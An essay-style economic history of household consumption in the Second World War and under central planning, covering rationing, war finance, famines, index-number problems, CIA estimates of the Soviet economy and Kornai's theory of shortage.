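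A fall of only 15% in Japanese household consumption between 1940 and 1944 is hard to believe. Military spending took 22% of Japan's output in 1940 and 76% of a slightly smaller output in 1944, so what remained for every other purpose fell by 70%. The 76% may be too high. It rests on current prices, and Harrison warns that nobody knows whether such figures understate or overstate Japan's real military burden. But Akira Hara's chapter on Japan in Harrison's volume is called "guns before rice", and the summary in Danny Reviews describes a drastic diversion from civilian consumption. Cohen's index itself falls to 28% below its 1940 level in 1945.

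Soldiers make the fall in German civilian consumption hard to measure. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, pointed out that the army fed, clothed and housed a growing share of German men, so household spending could fall without anyone consuming less. By 1943 about one German in eight was in uniform. If Overy's estimate divides household spending by the whole population, including soldiers, a 25% fall means the average civilian consumed about 14% less. Ten years later Harrison argued that the German civilian economy had been highly mobilized from early in the war, and that any slack was in wasteful military industry, not in household consumption.

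### Why some countries could spare more

A country must feed its people before it can arm. If keeping a person alive and working cost $1,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the United States could have spared 84% of its output at 1938 incomes and the Soviet Union 53%. The Soviet Union spent 61% on the war, even though its GDP fell by 34% between 1940 and 1942.

Poor countries' economies usually collapsed before they could mobilize heavily for war. As factories switched to weapons, they had less to sell to peasants, and peasants stopped selling food to the towns. This happened in Russia during the First World War, and China's economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison regards the Soviet Union as the exception, for reasons including coercion, national feeling, Allied aid, the country's size, and collectivization, which left farmers unable to withhold food from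 the towns.

The United States and Britain also entered the war with unemployed workers and unused plant, which they could use to expand output. Harrison calculates that growth in output covered about two thirds of the increase in American war spending, just over half of the British increase and at most a third of the German one. The Soviet economy was already short of workers in the late 1930s, so it could make more weapons only by cutting something else, mostly consumption.

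Foreign supply eased the burden for everyone except the Americans. Under Lend-Lease, which began in March 1941, the United States sent its allies weapons, food and machinery without asking for cash. Statisticians counted these goods twice, once as American war spending and again as British or Soviet war spending. Harrison therefore separates the resources a country used in the war from those it financed itself. In 1943 Britain used resources worth 57% of its net national income for the war but financed only 47% itself. The United States used 47% and financed 53%. Over the war, Britain's net imports were worth more than a year of its pre-war national income. Soviet net imports reached 10% of GDP in 1943.

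Even a rich country with allies could draft too many people. Harrison estimates that Britain's mobilisation reached its sustainable maximum when the country had roughly one worker in the defence industries and two in the civilian economy for each soldier. Taking more men into the army would have left soldiers without weapons or war workers without food and clothing. Churchill capped the army at about two million in March 1941 for this reason.

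### The Soviet home front

The Soviet government rationed food to about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees, and set the ration by a person's work. Typical daily bread rations ranged from 800 grams for workers in priority industries to 400 grams (less than 1,000 calories) for dependants. Bread supplied 80–90% of the calories in the ration. According to Harrison, the official rations were enough to keep only a privileged minority of essential workers alive, and the state did not always deliver them. Everyone else had to grow food, eat in a works canteen or buy from peasants.

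Collective farmers got no ration and had to live on their share of the farm's output and what they grew on their own plots. By 1943 farm-market prices were ten times their 1940 level. State-shop prices, excluding alcohol and tobacco, rose by only 14% over the same period, but there was little to buy. The volume of retail trade, farm markets included, had fallen to 36% of its pre-war level.

Hunger killed people far from the front. Donald Filtzer documents starvation among workers in the industrial towns of the Urals in *Hunger and War* (2015), which he edited with Wendy Goldman. In Siberia, 29 of every 1,000 townspeople died in 1942, compared with 21 in the countryside, even though the countryside had more of the very young and very old. Harrison writes that death rates then fell because the most vulnerable people were already dead, not because conditions had improved. Public order held even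 in Leningrad, where hunger and related causes killed about a million people, two fifths of the pre-war population, during the German siege.

The Soviet government paid for the war partly by changing whom it taxed. Turnover tax, the main source of revenue in the 1930s, brought in 106 billion roubles in 1940 but only 66 billion in 1942, because shops had so few goods to sell. Personal taxes rose from 9 billion roubles in 1940 to 37 billion in 1944. The state also sold bonds that workers could hardly refuse, and cash in circulation nearly tripled by 1945. Much of this cash ended up with peasants who had food to sell. In 1942 farming households saved almost two fifths of their cash income because they could find little to buy, while other households drew down their savings.

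The Soviet Union came close to collapse in 1942 because it had shifted too much of its economy to the war. Steel and fuel output fell about as steeply as output of consumer goods, and nobody replaced worn-out equipment. Running down equipment cushioned the fall in consumption for a while, but Harrison doubts the country could have kept up the effort of 1942 for more than a year. In 1943 rising output and Allied aid cut the share of workers needed for the war, directly or indirectly, from 52% to 42%. Consumption per worker still reached its lowest point that year, then recovered to about four fifths of its 1940 level in 1944.

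### Occupied Europe and the Hunger Plan

Germany protected its own households by taking from other countries. It charged defeated countries for the cost of occupying them and bought the rest of what it wanted largely on credit. When a Danish farmer sold bacon to Germany, Denmark's central bank paid him in kroner and received a claim on Germany that Germany never paid. Danes as a group then had more kroner but less bacon, which meant that Germany was forcing foreigners to save.

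Germany took 30–40% of wartime output in France, the Netherlands and Norway, and about as much in the industrial Czech lands. In 1942 its net imports equalled 17% of its national income, and by 1944 it held 7.5 million prisoners of war and foreign labourers. But extraction shrank the occupied economies. French GDP was 45% lower in 1943 than in 1939, so taking 35% of it yielded only 19% of pre-war output. Hein Klemann found that the occupied economies together were about twice the size of Germany's but supplied less than 30% of German war spending (cited in Broadberry and Harrison, *The Economics of the Second World War*).

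In the east, German planners intended to starve people. In the spring of 1941, officials led by Herbert Backe of the food ministry decided that the army that was to invade the Soviet Union should live off the land, and that Germany should take the grain that usually fed Soviet cities. They expected tens of millions to die. Harrison's *World War II* (2019) lists this Hunger Plan among the lessons Germany's leaders drew from the First World War.

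The German army could not seal off every city, and some food still got through. But about three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, very many of them from hunger, and large numbers of townspeople also died. When Germany ran short of food in the spring of 1942, the government cut bread and meat rations at home. In August Hermann Göring ordered the occupied territories to deliver far more food, and German rations rose again that autumn.

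Germany gained surprisingly little food by starving so many people to death in the occupied Soviet Union. Harrison notes that France supplied as much food as all of that territory, although German planners had counted on the east to make Germany self-sufficient. Farms that had lost their horses, tractors and men could not produce the expected surplus, no matter how many local people the occupiers denied food.

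### The Bengal famine of 1943

Britain's war also harmed people who do not appear in British consumption figures. Cormac Ó Gráda, whose findings Broadberry and Harrison summarize, estimates that famine killed 3–5% of the population of Bengal, then a province of British India. Bengal had about 60 million people, which implies roughly two to three million deaths.

Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off a source of rice for Bengal. A cyclone and a crop disease damaged the harvest at the end of that year. Officials had also removed rice stocks and confiscated boats near the coast to keep them from a possible Japanese invasion force, and other Indian provinces restricted exports of grain.

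War finance worsened the Bengal famine of 1943. The Indian government paid for a large part of Britain's military spending in India by creating rupees, and in return received sterling credits in London that Britain promised to honour after the war. Soldiers, contractors and factory workers in Calcutta had more money, and employers and the government supplied many of them with cheap food. Landless labourers and fishermen had neither higher pay nor subsidized rice, and many starved as the price of rice rose more than fourfold between early 1942 and August 1943.

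In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that this loss of purchasing power was the main cause of the famine. He estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Mark Tauger replied that the crop figures were little more than forecasts and missed most of the damage from the disease. If he is right, rice would have become very expensive even without the war boom. Ó Gráda accepts that Bengal had a real shortfall but thinks the authorities could have covered it if they had been willing to divert food from the war.

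Whether London could have sent more grain to India is disputed. In the summer of 1943 the Viceroy asked for half a million tons, enough to give 2.7 million people half a kilo a day for a year. The War Cabinet offered a fraction of that. Madhusree Mukerjee, in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010), blames Churchill and his advisers for the refusal and cites his contempt for Indians. Churchill's defenders point to the loss of ships to submarines and the needs of the campaigns in Europe. Shipping was scarce, but in allocating it in 1943 the government put building up food stocks in Britain ahead of famine relief.

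The Bengal famine differs from the Hunger Plan because no British official planned the deaths. How the burden was distributed is harder to excuse. Britain ended the war owing a large debt to the Indian state, but the labourers who had gone without rice in 1943 had no share in it.

### Keynes's inflationary gap

Within Britain and the United States, the problem was how to stop people from spending money they had earned making weapons. John Maynard Keynes set out the arithmetic in *How to Pay for the War* (1940). Suppose that households want to spend 100, but that the goods left for them after the war effort would cost only 80 at the old prices. The difference of 20 is the inflationary gap. Households will get 80 worth of goods whatever the government does, since there are no others. Policy can decide only what happens to the remaining 20:

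| How the gap closes | Prices | Who has a claim on goods after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise | up 25% | sellers, who keep the extra profit unless the state taxes it |
| Taxes | unchanged | nobody |
| Voluntary loans | unchanged | whoever bought the bonds |
| Deferred pay | unchanged | the workers who earned the money |
| Price control and rationing | unchanged | whoever holds the unspent cash |

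Keynes thought that Britain had relied too much on rising prices in the First World War. When goods that used to cost 80 sell for 100, the treasury taxes or borrows the sellers' extra profit. This helps the state pay for munitions, but workers give up a fifth of their consumption and own nothing in return, while business owners hold government bonds.

The method also works only while wages lag behind prices. If unions win a 25% raise to make up for higher prices, households have 125 to spend on goods that now cost 100. Prices must then rise by another 25%, to 56% above their starting level, and households still get the same goods.

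Keynes did not want to rely on voluntary saving alone, because the people with the most money to lend were not the ones whose spending had grown most. He proposed to withhold part of everyone's pay above a minimum, on a rising scale, and credit it to blocked accounts. The government would release this deferred pay after the war, preferably in the first slump, when extra spending would create jobs instead of raising prices. He wanted a tax on wealth to help fund the repayment. To protect the poor, he added family allowances and a ration of necessities at a low fixed price.

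### Taxes, loans and deferred pay in practice

The British government used Keynes's approach to national income in its budget of April 1941. It raised the standard rate of income tax to 50% and lowered the thresholds, so that millions of wage earners paid income tax for the first time. It treated the extra tax from the lower thresholds as a loan, called post-war credits. The credits were a form of deferred pay, on a much smaller scale than Keynes had wanted, and the government did not finish repaying them until the 1970s.

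In the United States, the number of people paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. From 1943, employers deducted the tax from wages, so workers never received the money. Taxes covered a little under half of American war spending, and the government borrowed most of the rest.

A tax may cut spending by less than the amount collected, because people who have savings may keep up their purchases and save less. If they cut their saving by 1 for every 4 they pay in tax, a tax of 20 reduces spending by only 15, and a quarter of the gap remains. Taxes on low wages close the gap more reliably because the people who pay them have little to save, but these households also find it hardest to consume less.

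War bonds had a similar weakness, since they reduced consumption only when buyers spent less to pay for them. A worker who agreed to put a tenth of his pay into bonds spent less, but a rich family that moved money from a savings account into bonds did not. Bonds sold to banks did even less to restrain spending, since the banks could pay for them by creating new deposits. Campaigns in factories and schools therefore mattered even when they raised small sums. The most popular American bond cost $18.75 and paid $25 after ten years, a return of 2.9% a year.

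Germans put the money they could not spend into savings banks, and the government borrowed it from the banks, mostly without war-loan campaigns that people could have refused to support.

### Rationing and price control

British officials had studied the First World War and began planning food control well before the Second. According to Harrison, they had concluded by 1932 that controlling food prices and rents would be central to preventing inflation, because food took 60% of working-class spending. In 1936 William Beveridge proposed a rationing system with a food controller and a separate plan for each foodstuff. Most of this was ready when the war began. Officials also considered wage control essential, but the government held back because it feared workers would resist.

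The government subsidized food. The official cost-of-living index stood at 130 in both December 1941 and December 1944 (September 1939 = 100), which made it harder for unions to demand higher pay. A broader index of consumer prices rose by 12% over those years because the government had concentrated on the prices in the official index. By the end of 1944, average weekly earnings in industry were 76% higher than before the war, and consumer prices were about 50% higher. Before tax, the average industrial worker could therefore have bought 17% more than in 1938. Consumption per head was nevertheless lower than in 1938, because taxes and savings absorbed the money and goods were scarce.

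A fixed weekly ration works for goods that everyone uses and that the state can supply steadily, such as sugar or butter, but not for tinned salmon if there is only one tin for every ten people. Britain introduced points rationing for such scarce goods in December 1941, and the United States followed in 1943. Each person received points for a period and could spend them on any food in the scheme. A shopper paid for a tin with both money and points.

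Points therefore acted as a second currency, which officials handed out equally. Suppose everyone has 20 points, and salmon requires 10 and beans 2. If salmon sells out while beans pile up, officials can raise salmon to 16 points and lower beans to 1. This shifts demand from salmon to beans without changing money prices, and a poor family still has as many points to spend on salmon as a rich one. Households had some choice among goods, but their choices did not determine what was produced.

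Rationing needs price control as well, or sellers will charge whatever the better-off can pay for their rations. In the spring of 1942, the US Office of Price Administration froze most prices at the highest level they had reached that March. Hugh Rockoff, in *Drastic Measures* (1984), judges that American wartime controls restrained inflation, but he also describes how sellers got round them. Some sold meat and petrol on the black market. Others charged the legal price but put more fat into hamburger or made chocolate bars smaller.

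A firm could also raise what its customers paid, legally, by dropping its cheaper goods. A shirtmaker might sell a plain shirt for $1 and a better one for $2, and earn more on the better one. With cotton scarce and every shirt certain to sell, he would stop making the plain one. Both legal prices would be unchanged, but a family that used to buy plain shirts would pay twice as much. Poorer households lose most from this, and the price index may not record it. Britain responded with its Utility scheme, under which manufacturers made clothes and furniture of approved design and quality at controlled prices.

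### Why voters accepted it

British and American voters put up with controls they would have rejected a few years earlier. The enemy was the most obvious reason, but governments also tried to make the sacrifice look fair. Britain taxed excess profits at 100% from 1940, and both countries taxed the highest incomes at more than 90%. In Britain, rich and poor had the same butter ration, although anyone with enough money could eat in restaurants without using coupons. Broadberry and Harrison report that rationing kept the distribution of food in Britain fair throughout the war, and poorer families had better access to milk than before the war.

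People were also giving up goods only until victory, and many of them held bonds or savings that they expected to spend afterwards. Soviet peasants in 1932 and Germans who bought Volkswagen stamps in 1938 had less assurance that they would be able to consume more later, because they could not vote out a government that broke its promises.

Support for controls weakened quickly once the fighting stopped. Congress let American price controls lapse in mid-1946, and consumer prices rose 18% that year. When the government restored meat controls, ranchers kept their cattle off the market and butchers' shops emptied. President Truman ended meat controls in October, but his party still lost both houses of Congress the next month. In Britain, where the government wanted factories to export, some rationing lasted until 1954. The government rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during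 the war.

### What became of the savings

American households saved roughly a quarter of their disposable income in 1943 and 1944. They had higher pay but could not buy new cars, because factories had stopped making them in February 1942. After the war they bought cars, refrigerators and houses in great numbers. Car output rose from about 2 million in 1946 to 5 million in 1949.

Robert Higgs found that Americans paid for the postwar boom by saving much less of their current income, and that they did not, on the whole, run down their cash and bonds in the first years of peace. Their wartime savings may still have mattered, since a family with money in the bank has less need to save more. British households also saved very little in the late 1940s, and they spent some of their wartime savings as far as rationing allowed.

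Inflation reduced what Americans could buy with their war bond savings. Someone who paid $18.75 for a bond in 1943 received $25 in 1953, but prices had risen by 54%, so the $25 bought about 14% less than $18.75 had in 1943. Savers in the defeated countries lost far more. Inflation destroyed most Japanese savings after 1945, and the 1948 currency reform in western Germany left savers with less than a tenth of their balances.

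In December 1947 the Soviet government cancelled much of households' wartime savings by decree. It ended rationing and replaced the currency, giving one new rouble for every ten old ones held in cash. Small deposits in savings banks kept their full value, which protected many townspeople. Peasants who had sold food at wartime prices and kept the money at home lost nine tenths of it.

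## Measuring output made for the state

Any estimate of the military or consumption share of output depends on prices, because statisticians can add tanks to loaves only by valuing both in money. In a competitive market, prices reflect both what goods are worth to buyers and what resources they take to make. If a coat costs as much as twenty loaves and people buy both, the last coat is worth about twenty loaves to its buyer, and making it uses resources that could have produced about twenty loaves. Governments, not consumers, buy tanks, using taxes or borrowed money and often paying whatever price covers the maker's costs. In the Soviet Union, officials set the price of steel as well as the amount produced.

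Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, illustrates the difficulty with two American bombers. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurized cabin. Suppose a factory makes 100 B-24s one year and 50 B-29s the next. Output has risen by half if a B-29 is worth three B-24s, but fallen by a quarter if it is worth only one and a half.

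For a new car model, statisticians ask the maker what the added features cost and treat any further price increase as inflation. Field thinks this would not work for bombers, which never faced a true market test. During the war, officials at the US Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was based on hours worked, adjusted upward for assumed gains in productivity. If hours rose by 10% and statisticians assumed a 5% productivity gain, recorded output rose by more than 15%, regardless of how many planes the factory made.

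### The Gerschenkron effect

Even accurate prices can give very different growth rates, depending on the year they come from. Suppose that an economy goes from making 1 machine and 10 cloths to making 10 machines and 12 cloths:

| | Early year | Late year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 10 | |
| Cloths | 10 | 12 | |
| Output at early prices (machine 10, cloth 1) | 20 | 112 | 5.6 times |
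| Output at late prices (both 2) | 22 | 44 | 2 times |

Early prices give the higher figure because they put the most weight on machines, whose output grew fastest. The pattern is common because mass production makes machinery cheaper relative to farm products and light industrial goods, as *Index Number Relativity* explains for the Soviet case. Economists call it the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied Soviet machinery output. It also appears in market economies. *Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* cites his calculation that American machinery output grew more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but doubled at 1939 prices.

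Both answers in the example are correct, but they apply to different mixes of goods. If prices reflect what the economy must give up to make each good, the late economy could make at most twice the original, mostly cloth mix, or 2 machines and 20 cloths. By the same assumption, the early economy, where machines were ten times as expensive as cloth, could have made at most 1/5.6 of the late mix, so capacity to make that machine-rich mix grew at least 5.6 times. The lower number is more useful for estimating how many more clothes households could have had.

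Official Soviet statistics used 1926/27 prices for decades, and by that measure national income rose more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950. Western estimates were lower but also depended on the base year. For 1928–37, Abram Bergson found growth of 11.9% a year at 1928 prices and only about 5% at 1937 prices.

### Bergson's adjusted factor cost

Soviet prices did not reflect what the economy gave up to make each good. Consumer goods carried heavy turnover tax, many producer goods received subsidies, and firms paid little or nothing for the use of capital and land. Bergson's solution was adjusted factor cost, which values a good by the labour, capital and land that go into it. Pfouts and Rosefielde (1995), in *Neoclassical Norms and the Valuation of National Product in the Soviet Union*, list the usual corrections, which the table applies to two goods with invented prices:

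| Roubles per unit | Bread | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Official price | 50 | 80 |
| Subtract turnover tax | −30 | 0 |
| Add subsidy | 0 | +20 |
| Subtract accounting profit | −2 | 0 |
| Add a uniform interest charge on capital | +3 | +10 |
| Add land rent | +4 | 0 |
| Adjusted factor cost | 25 | 110 |

If an economy makes 100 units of bread and 50 machines, bread accounts for 56% of output at official prices but 31% at adjusted factor cost, even though people eat the same amount in both cases.

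The adjusted prices are meant to measure capacity to produce. In the example, giving up one machine should free enough labour, capital and land to make about 4.4 units of bread. This holds at best in the long run because, as Feldman pointed out, a rolling mill cannot weave cloth. The adjusted prices also do not measure welfare, since output at adjusted factor cost is the same even if all 50 machines rust in a yard because no factory can use them.

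Pfouts and Rosefielde doubt that the method measures capacity either. They argue that correcting prices enterprise by enterprise does not reliably show how much of one good the economy must give up to make another. One reason for doubt is that costs include waste. If a badly run plant uses twice as much labour as it needs, its product gets a greater weight in national output. Bergson defended his prices by arguing that they reflected the real trade-offs on average, even if not for every good.

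### Whether weapons belong in national product

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of American national income accounting, questioned whether military spending should count as output. The cost of an army that protects a bakery could be seen as an expense of making bread, like the flour, which national accounts do not count separately. Kuznets thought that in peacetime, government spending should count only if it supplies consumers or adds to the country's capital, in which he included durable military equipment. He made an exception for wars of national survival, when victory was as important an aim as individual welfare. By this reasoning, a Soviet soldier's pay would count as output in 1943 but not in 1975.

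Robert Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992) goes further and removes all military spending. The table shows how much this matters for the United States (1939 = 100):

| | 1941 | 1943 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official real GNP | 127 | 178 | 189 | 153 |
| Kuznets's peacetime concept | 122 | 118 | 126 | 147 |
| GNP without military spending | 119 | 102 | 114 | 145 |
| Higgs's estimate of consumption per head | 109 | 102 | 107 | 126 |

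Output fell by 19% by the official measure in 1946, the year Americans went back to buying cars and refrigerators, but output excluding military spending rose by 27%. The war years look worse in the third row than in the fourth because private investment fell by 64% between 1941 and 1943. The drop in nonmilitary output therefore overstates what households lost.

Leaving weapons out of GNP makes it a better measure of welfare but a worse measure of how much the country could produce. The official figures understate what the economy gave up by putting people in uniform, because they value soldiers' work at what the government paid them. A column in VoxEU's debate on the war estimates that American servicemen typically received, in cash and kind, about two thirds of an unskilled worker's earnings.

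### Did Americans consume more during the war?

In the official series, total American consumption was 16% higher in 1944 than in 1939, a smaller rise than in Cohen's older index. Most of this increase came before the country entered the war. Consumption per head was about the same in 1944 as in 1941.

Higgs argues that even this is too favourable, because official price indexes missed black-market prices, worse quality and the disappearance of cheap product lines. He divided spending by a price index that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz designed to correct for price controls. By this estimate, consumption per head fell by 6% between 1941 and 1943 and was still slightly below its 1941 level in 1945. People also worked more for what they consumed. The average manufacturing week rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and the rate of disabling injuries per hour rose by more than 30% between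 1940 and 1943.

Mason, in *Guns and Ice Cream*, defends the view that civilians did not pay for the military build-up. He starts from 1940 instead of 1941 and finds that official consumption per head was 5% higher in 1944. Whether this gain survives depends on how much wartime inflation the official index missed:

| Source of the price correction | Understatement of prices in 1944 | Change in consumption per head, 1940–44 |
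|---|---|---|
| None (official figures) | 0% | +5% |
| Mills and Rockoff | 4.9% | 0% |
| Friedman and Schwartz | 7.7% | −2 to −3% |
| Kuznets | 13.4% | −7% |

These corrections apply to output as a whole. Munitions prices rose less than consumer prices, so Higgs suspects that even Friedman and Schwartz's correction is too small for household goods. Mason cites a different estimate by Rockoff in which consumption per person still rises modestly.

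Counting quantities of particular goods avoids the price problem. Mason reports that civilians ate 154 pounds of meat per head in 1944, up from 142 in 1940, and bought about 5% more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941. He adds that the richest tenth's share of income fell from 45% in 1940 to 33% in 1945, so most families probably did better than the average suggests. But the government kept meat and shoes available, unlike other goods such as cars.

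Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, agrees with Higgs that the statistics mislead, but stresses that civilians were well fed. Higgs thinks civilians were probably better off during the war than in the 1930s. According to the VoxEU column, consumption per head stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war, but Higgs's estimate for 1945 is 2.5% above that level. The evidence supports Higgs's view that there was no consumption boom after 1941, but it does not show a large fall, which makes the American case very different from the Soviet or German one.

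Canada provides a partial check, since it entered the war two years before the United States. In *The myth of wartime prosperity*, Geloso and Pender (2023) removed military spending from Canadian output and built a new price index to account for price controls. An AIER article on these adjustments reports that Canadian living standards fell during the war.

### The CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy

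Western governments did not trust official Soviet growth rates, so the CIA estimated its own. It largely followed Bergson's method, weighting each branch's output by adjusted factor cost. Relying on physical quantities helped it avoid hidden inflation, which occurs when a factory replaces a cheap coat with a slightly different one at twice the price and statisticians record the price increase as an improvement in quality. But like Allen's estimates for the 1930s, the CIA's could miss real changes in quality.

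The estimates had political uses. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, reports of slowing Soviet growth eased fears that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States. When the agency estimated that the Soviet economy had grown only 2.5% in 1963, President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to present the finding in western European capitals.

After the Cold War, many people thought the CIA had been badly wrong about the Soviet economy. Trachtenberg (2018) quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's charge in 1990 that the United States had for forty years greatly overestimated the size and growth of the Soviet economy. Two Soviet writers, Vasily Selyunin and Grigory Khanin, had claimed in 1987 that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, not ninetyfold as the official figures implied. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*,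 considers the criticism of the CIA unduly harsh and thinks the agency's work had considerable merit, particularly on growth rates.

Growth is easier to estimate than size, because a constant percentage error in the level cancels out. If the CIA overstated Soviet output by a third every year, its growth rates would still be right. Comparing the size of two economies requires a common set of prices, so the Gerschenkron effect applies again. In a 1981 study for Congress, Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards put Soviet consumption per head in 1976 at about 43% of the American level at dollar prices, but only 28% at rouble prices. The dollar figure was higher because Soviet households consumed relatively more of what was cheap at home, such as bread and potatoes, and these goods had more weight at dollar prices. The geometric mean of the two figures, the usual compromise, was 34%.

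Military spending was even harder to measure, because the Soviet government kept most of it secret. The CIA counted weapons and troops and then estimated what they cost in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of Soviet GNP, from 6–8% to 11–13%, because new information showed that weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed, not because it had found a much larger army. This meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had thought and that the burden on the rest of the economy was heavier.

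### Evidence without prices

Researchers can avoid these valuation problems by measuring people's bodies or how they spend their time, though each measure reflects only part of household consumption.

Adult height depends heavily on food, disease and work in childhood, especially in the first few years. If army recruits are shorter than those of a decade earlier, they probably had a harder childhood, and price controls cannot hide this. But researchers cannot tell from height alone whether people had a poor diet or were often ill, and height hardly responds to what people consume as adults. Famine can also distort the measure by killing the weakest children, which may leave survivors taller than the full generation would have been. Once children are well fed, researchers can learn little about living standards from height, because household goods such as refrigerators don't make people taller.

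Mortality reacts faster and reveals disasters that average consumption can hide. Comparisons of death rates need to allow for an ageing population, as in England in the 1930s. Death rates can also move independently of consumption. Soviet men's life expectancy fell from about 66 years in the mid-1960s to about 62 around 1980, while estimates of consumption per head rose. Heavy drinking was a major reason for the fall, and spending on vodka counts as consumption.

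Calorie intake shows whether people had enough to eat only when researchers also know how much energy those people used. A logger who eats 3,000 calories and needs 3,500 is hungrier than a clerk who eats 2,400 and needs 2,200. National averages hide who went without food, as they do for 1932–33. They also count a calorie of potato the same as a calorie of beef, so a poor country can appear to have nearly caught up with a rich one while its people still eat mostly starch.

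Price indexes leave out the time shoppers spend in queues. If a kilo of meat costs 2 roubles and requires an hour in line, someone who could have earned 1 rouble in that hour gives up the equivalent of 3 roubles. A pensioner who values the hour at 20 kopecks gives up 2.20. Estimates of the total loss from queuing therefore depend on a value of time that researchers have to assume. Diaries can record the hours themselves more reliably, but shorter queues do not always mean that goods have become easier to find. Shoppers may have learned that the shop has no meat and stopped going.

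## Shortage and consumer choice under central planning

Shoppers in the Soviet Union and much of eastern Europe still queued for meat, shoes and furniture in the 1980s. By then their governments wanted them to live better, and consumption per head was well above its level of the early 1950s.

### How the plan supplied households

Party leaders first decided roughly how much output should go to investment, defence and consumption. Planners then drew up a balance for each important material, showing where the year's steel or timber would come from and which ministries would receive it. The ministries divided the plan into output targets for their factories. Planners also compared the wages firms would pay with the value, at fixed retail prices, of the goods that would reach the shops. Kim and Shida (2014), in *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics*, point out that shortages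 would hardly have occurred if such plans had worked as intended.

In practice, plans never worked out exactly, and shops could run short even when planners had matched supply to expected spending. For example, planners might expect households to spend 100 and send the shops goods worth 100. A machine works then falls behind its target and pays overtime to catch up, which raises household spending to 103. Its ministry also obtains timber meant for a furniture factory, so the supply of consumer goods drops to 97. The shops are now 6 short, although nobody decided to cut consumption. Ministries protected defence and heavy industry first, partly because a missing steel delivery could stop a dozen other factories, while a shortage of sofas didn't hold up production elsewhere. As a result, many failures in other industries led to shortages of consumer goods.

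Prices did little to close the gap between supply and demand. Governments avoided raising food prices for fear of unrest. An East German bread roll cost 5 pfennigs for three decades, and bread in the Soviet Union was so cheap that some people fed it to their pigs.

Managers earned bonuses for meeting targets that officials set in tons, metres or roubles, so a factory could meet its targets with goods that customers disliked. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans measured output by weight. *The Myth of Output Collapse After Communism* gives the example of Soviet fishermen whose excellent fresh catch was turned into preserves that were often inedible. The processing destroyed most of the fish's value, but the national accounts recorded the processing as value added.

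### Kornai's theory of shortage

The Hungarian economist János Kornai thought that better planning would not remove shortages, because they resulted from how state firms behaved. He set out the theory in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). His article *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979) contrasts capitalist firms, which usually stop producing more because they run out of buyers, with firms in the "classical" socialist economy, which stop because they run out of some input, such as steel, electricity or skilled workers.

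Kornai traced the difference to the soft budget constraint, a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A private firm that keeps spending more than it earns eventually closes. A socialist firm in the same position could ask its ministry for a subsidy, a lower tax, a loan that nobody expected it to repay, or permission to charge more. A manager who was fairly sure of help had little reason to refuse an expensive input that might help him meet his target. Kornai and Ágnes Matits later examined the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that the profit a firm kept after taxes and subsidies bore little relation to what it had originally earned.

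With money no longer a serious limit, firms wanted almost any amount of inputs. They also had reason to hoard them, since a manager could lose his bonus over a late delivery but faced no penalty for holding extra stock. Hoarding can create a shortage even when there is enough to go round. In an invented example, ten factories each need 100 tons of steel, and the steelworks produce exactly 1,000 tons. Nine managers ask for 130 tons to be safe, and the tenth asks for the 100 he needs. Requests come to 1,270 tons, so the ministry cuts each by the same proportion. The nine receive about 102 tons each and store the extra 2. The tenth gets 79, misses his target, and asks for 130 or more the next year.

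Investment made the shortage worse. Kornai described an "investment hunger" that affected everyone from factory directors to ministers. A bigger plant brought its director more prestige and bargaining power, and if it lost money, the state would pay. Private owners also like to expand, but the fear of losing their capital holds most of them back. Socialist managers competed for a place in the investment plan and often understated the cost to get one. Once construction had begun, the state found it hard to refuse them the rest of the money. The country therefore started more projects than its builders and cement works could finish.

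Households, unlike state firms, had a hard budget constraint, because nobody covered a family's losses. When a state firm and a family both wanted cement, petrol or a van, the firm could pay any price and often had an official allocation too. Kornai compared the economy to a hydraulic system in which firms "pump out" any slack, including some of what might have gone to households.

A family that did not find what it wanted could queue, try other shops, join a waiting list or give up. It could also buy something else, such as tinned fish instead of beef, which Kornai called forced substitution. Shortages often existed alongside unsold stock, such as coats that nobody wanted. Sellers had little reason to improve their goods or to be polite, since most customers had nowhere better to go.

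The theory explains why planners who wanted to end shortages kept failing. If they built another steelworks, firms used the steel to start more projects. If they raised the retail price of petrol, families bought less, but state firms could take what the families had given up. Punishing managers who hoarded would not work for long either, because a manager who stopped hoarding risked missing his target.

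Stanisław Gomulka objected in 1985 that soft budgets alone would not cause shortages. If prices could move freely, firms with plenty of money would bid them up, causing inflation instead. Shortages therefore also require the state to hold prices down. This seems right for steel and even more so for consumer goods, because households had limited incomes and a high enough price would have ended any queue. But higher prices would not have been a complete remedy. As long as the state kept covering firms' losses, it would have had to keep raising prices, and households would still have got fewer goods.

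### Waiting for a car

East Germans who ordered a Trabant, a small two-stroke car made in Zwickau, waited 10 to 11 years for it, according to the Scottish newspaper The Courier. The newspaper mentions a man who ordered in 1974 and waited until 1985. Hungarians ordered theirs through Merkur, the only company with a licence to import cars. Jalopnik's *When Trabants Were Like Ferraris* reproduces an order form dated 2 June 1982, with delivery expected in 1987, though the buyer, József Ekker, found a way to get the car two years early.

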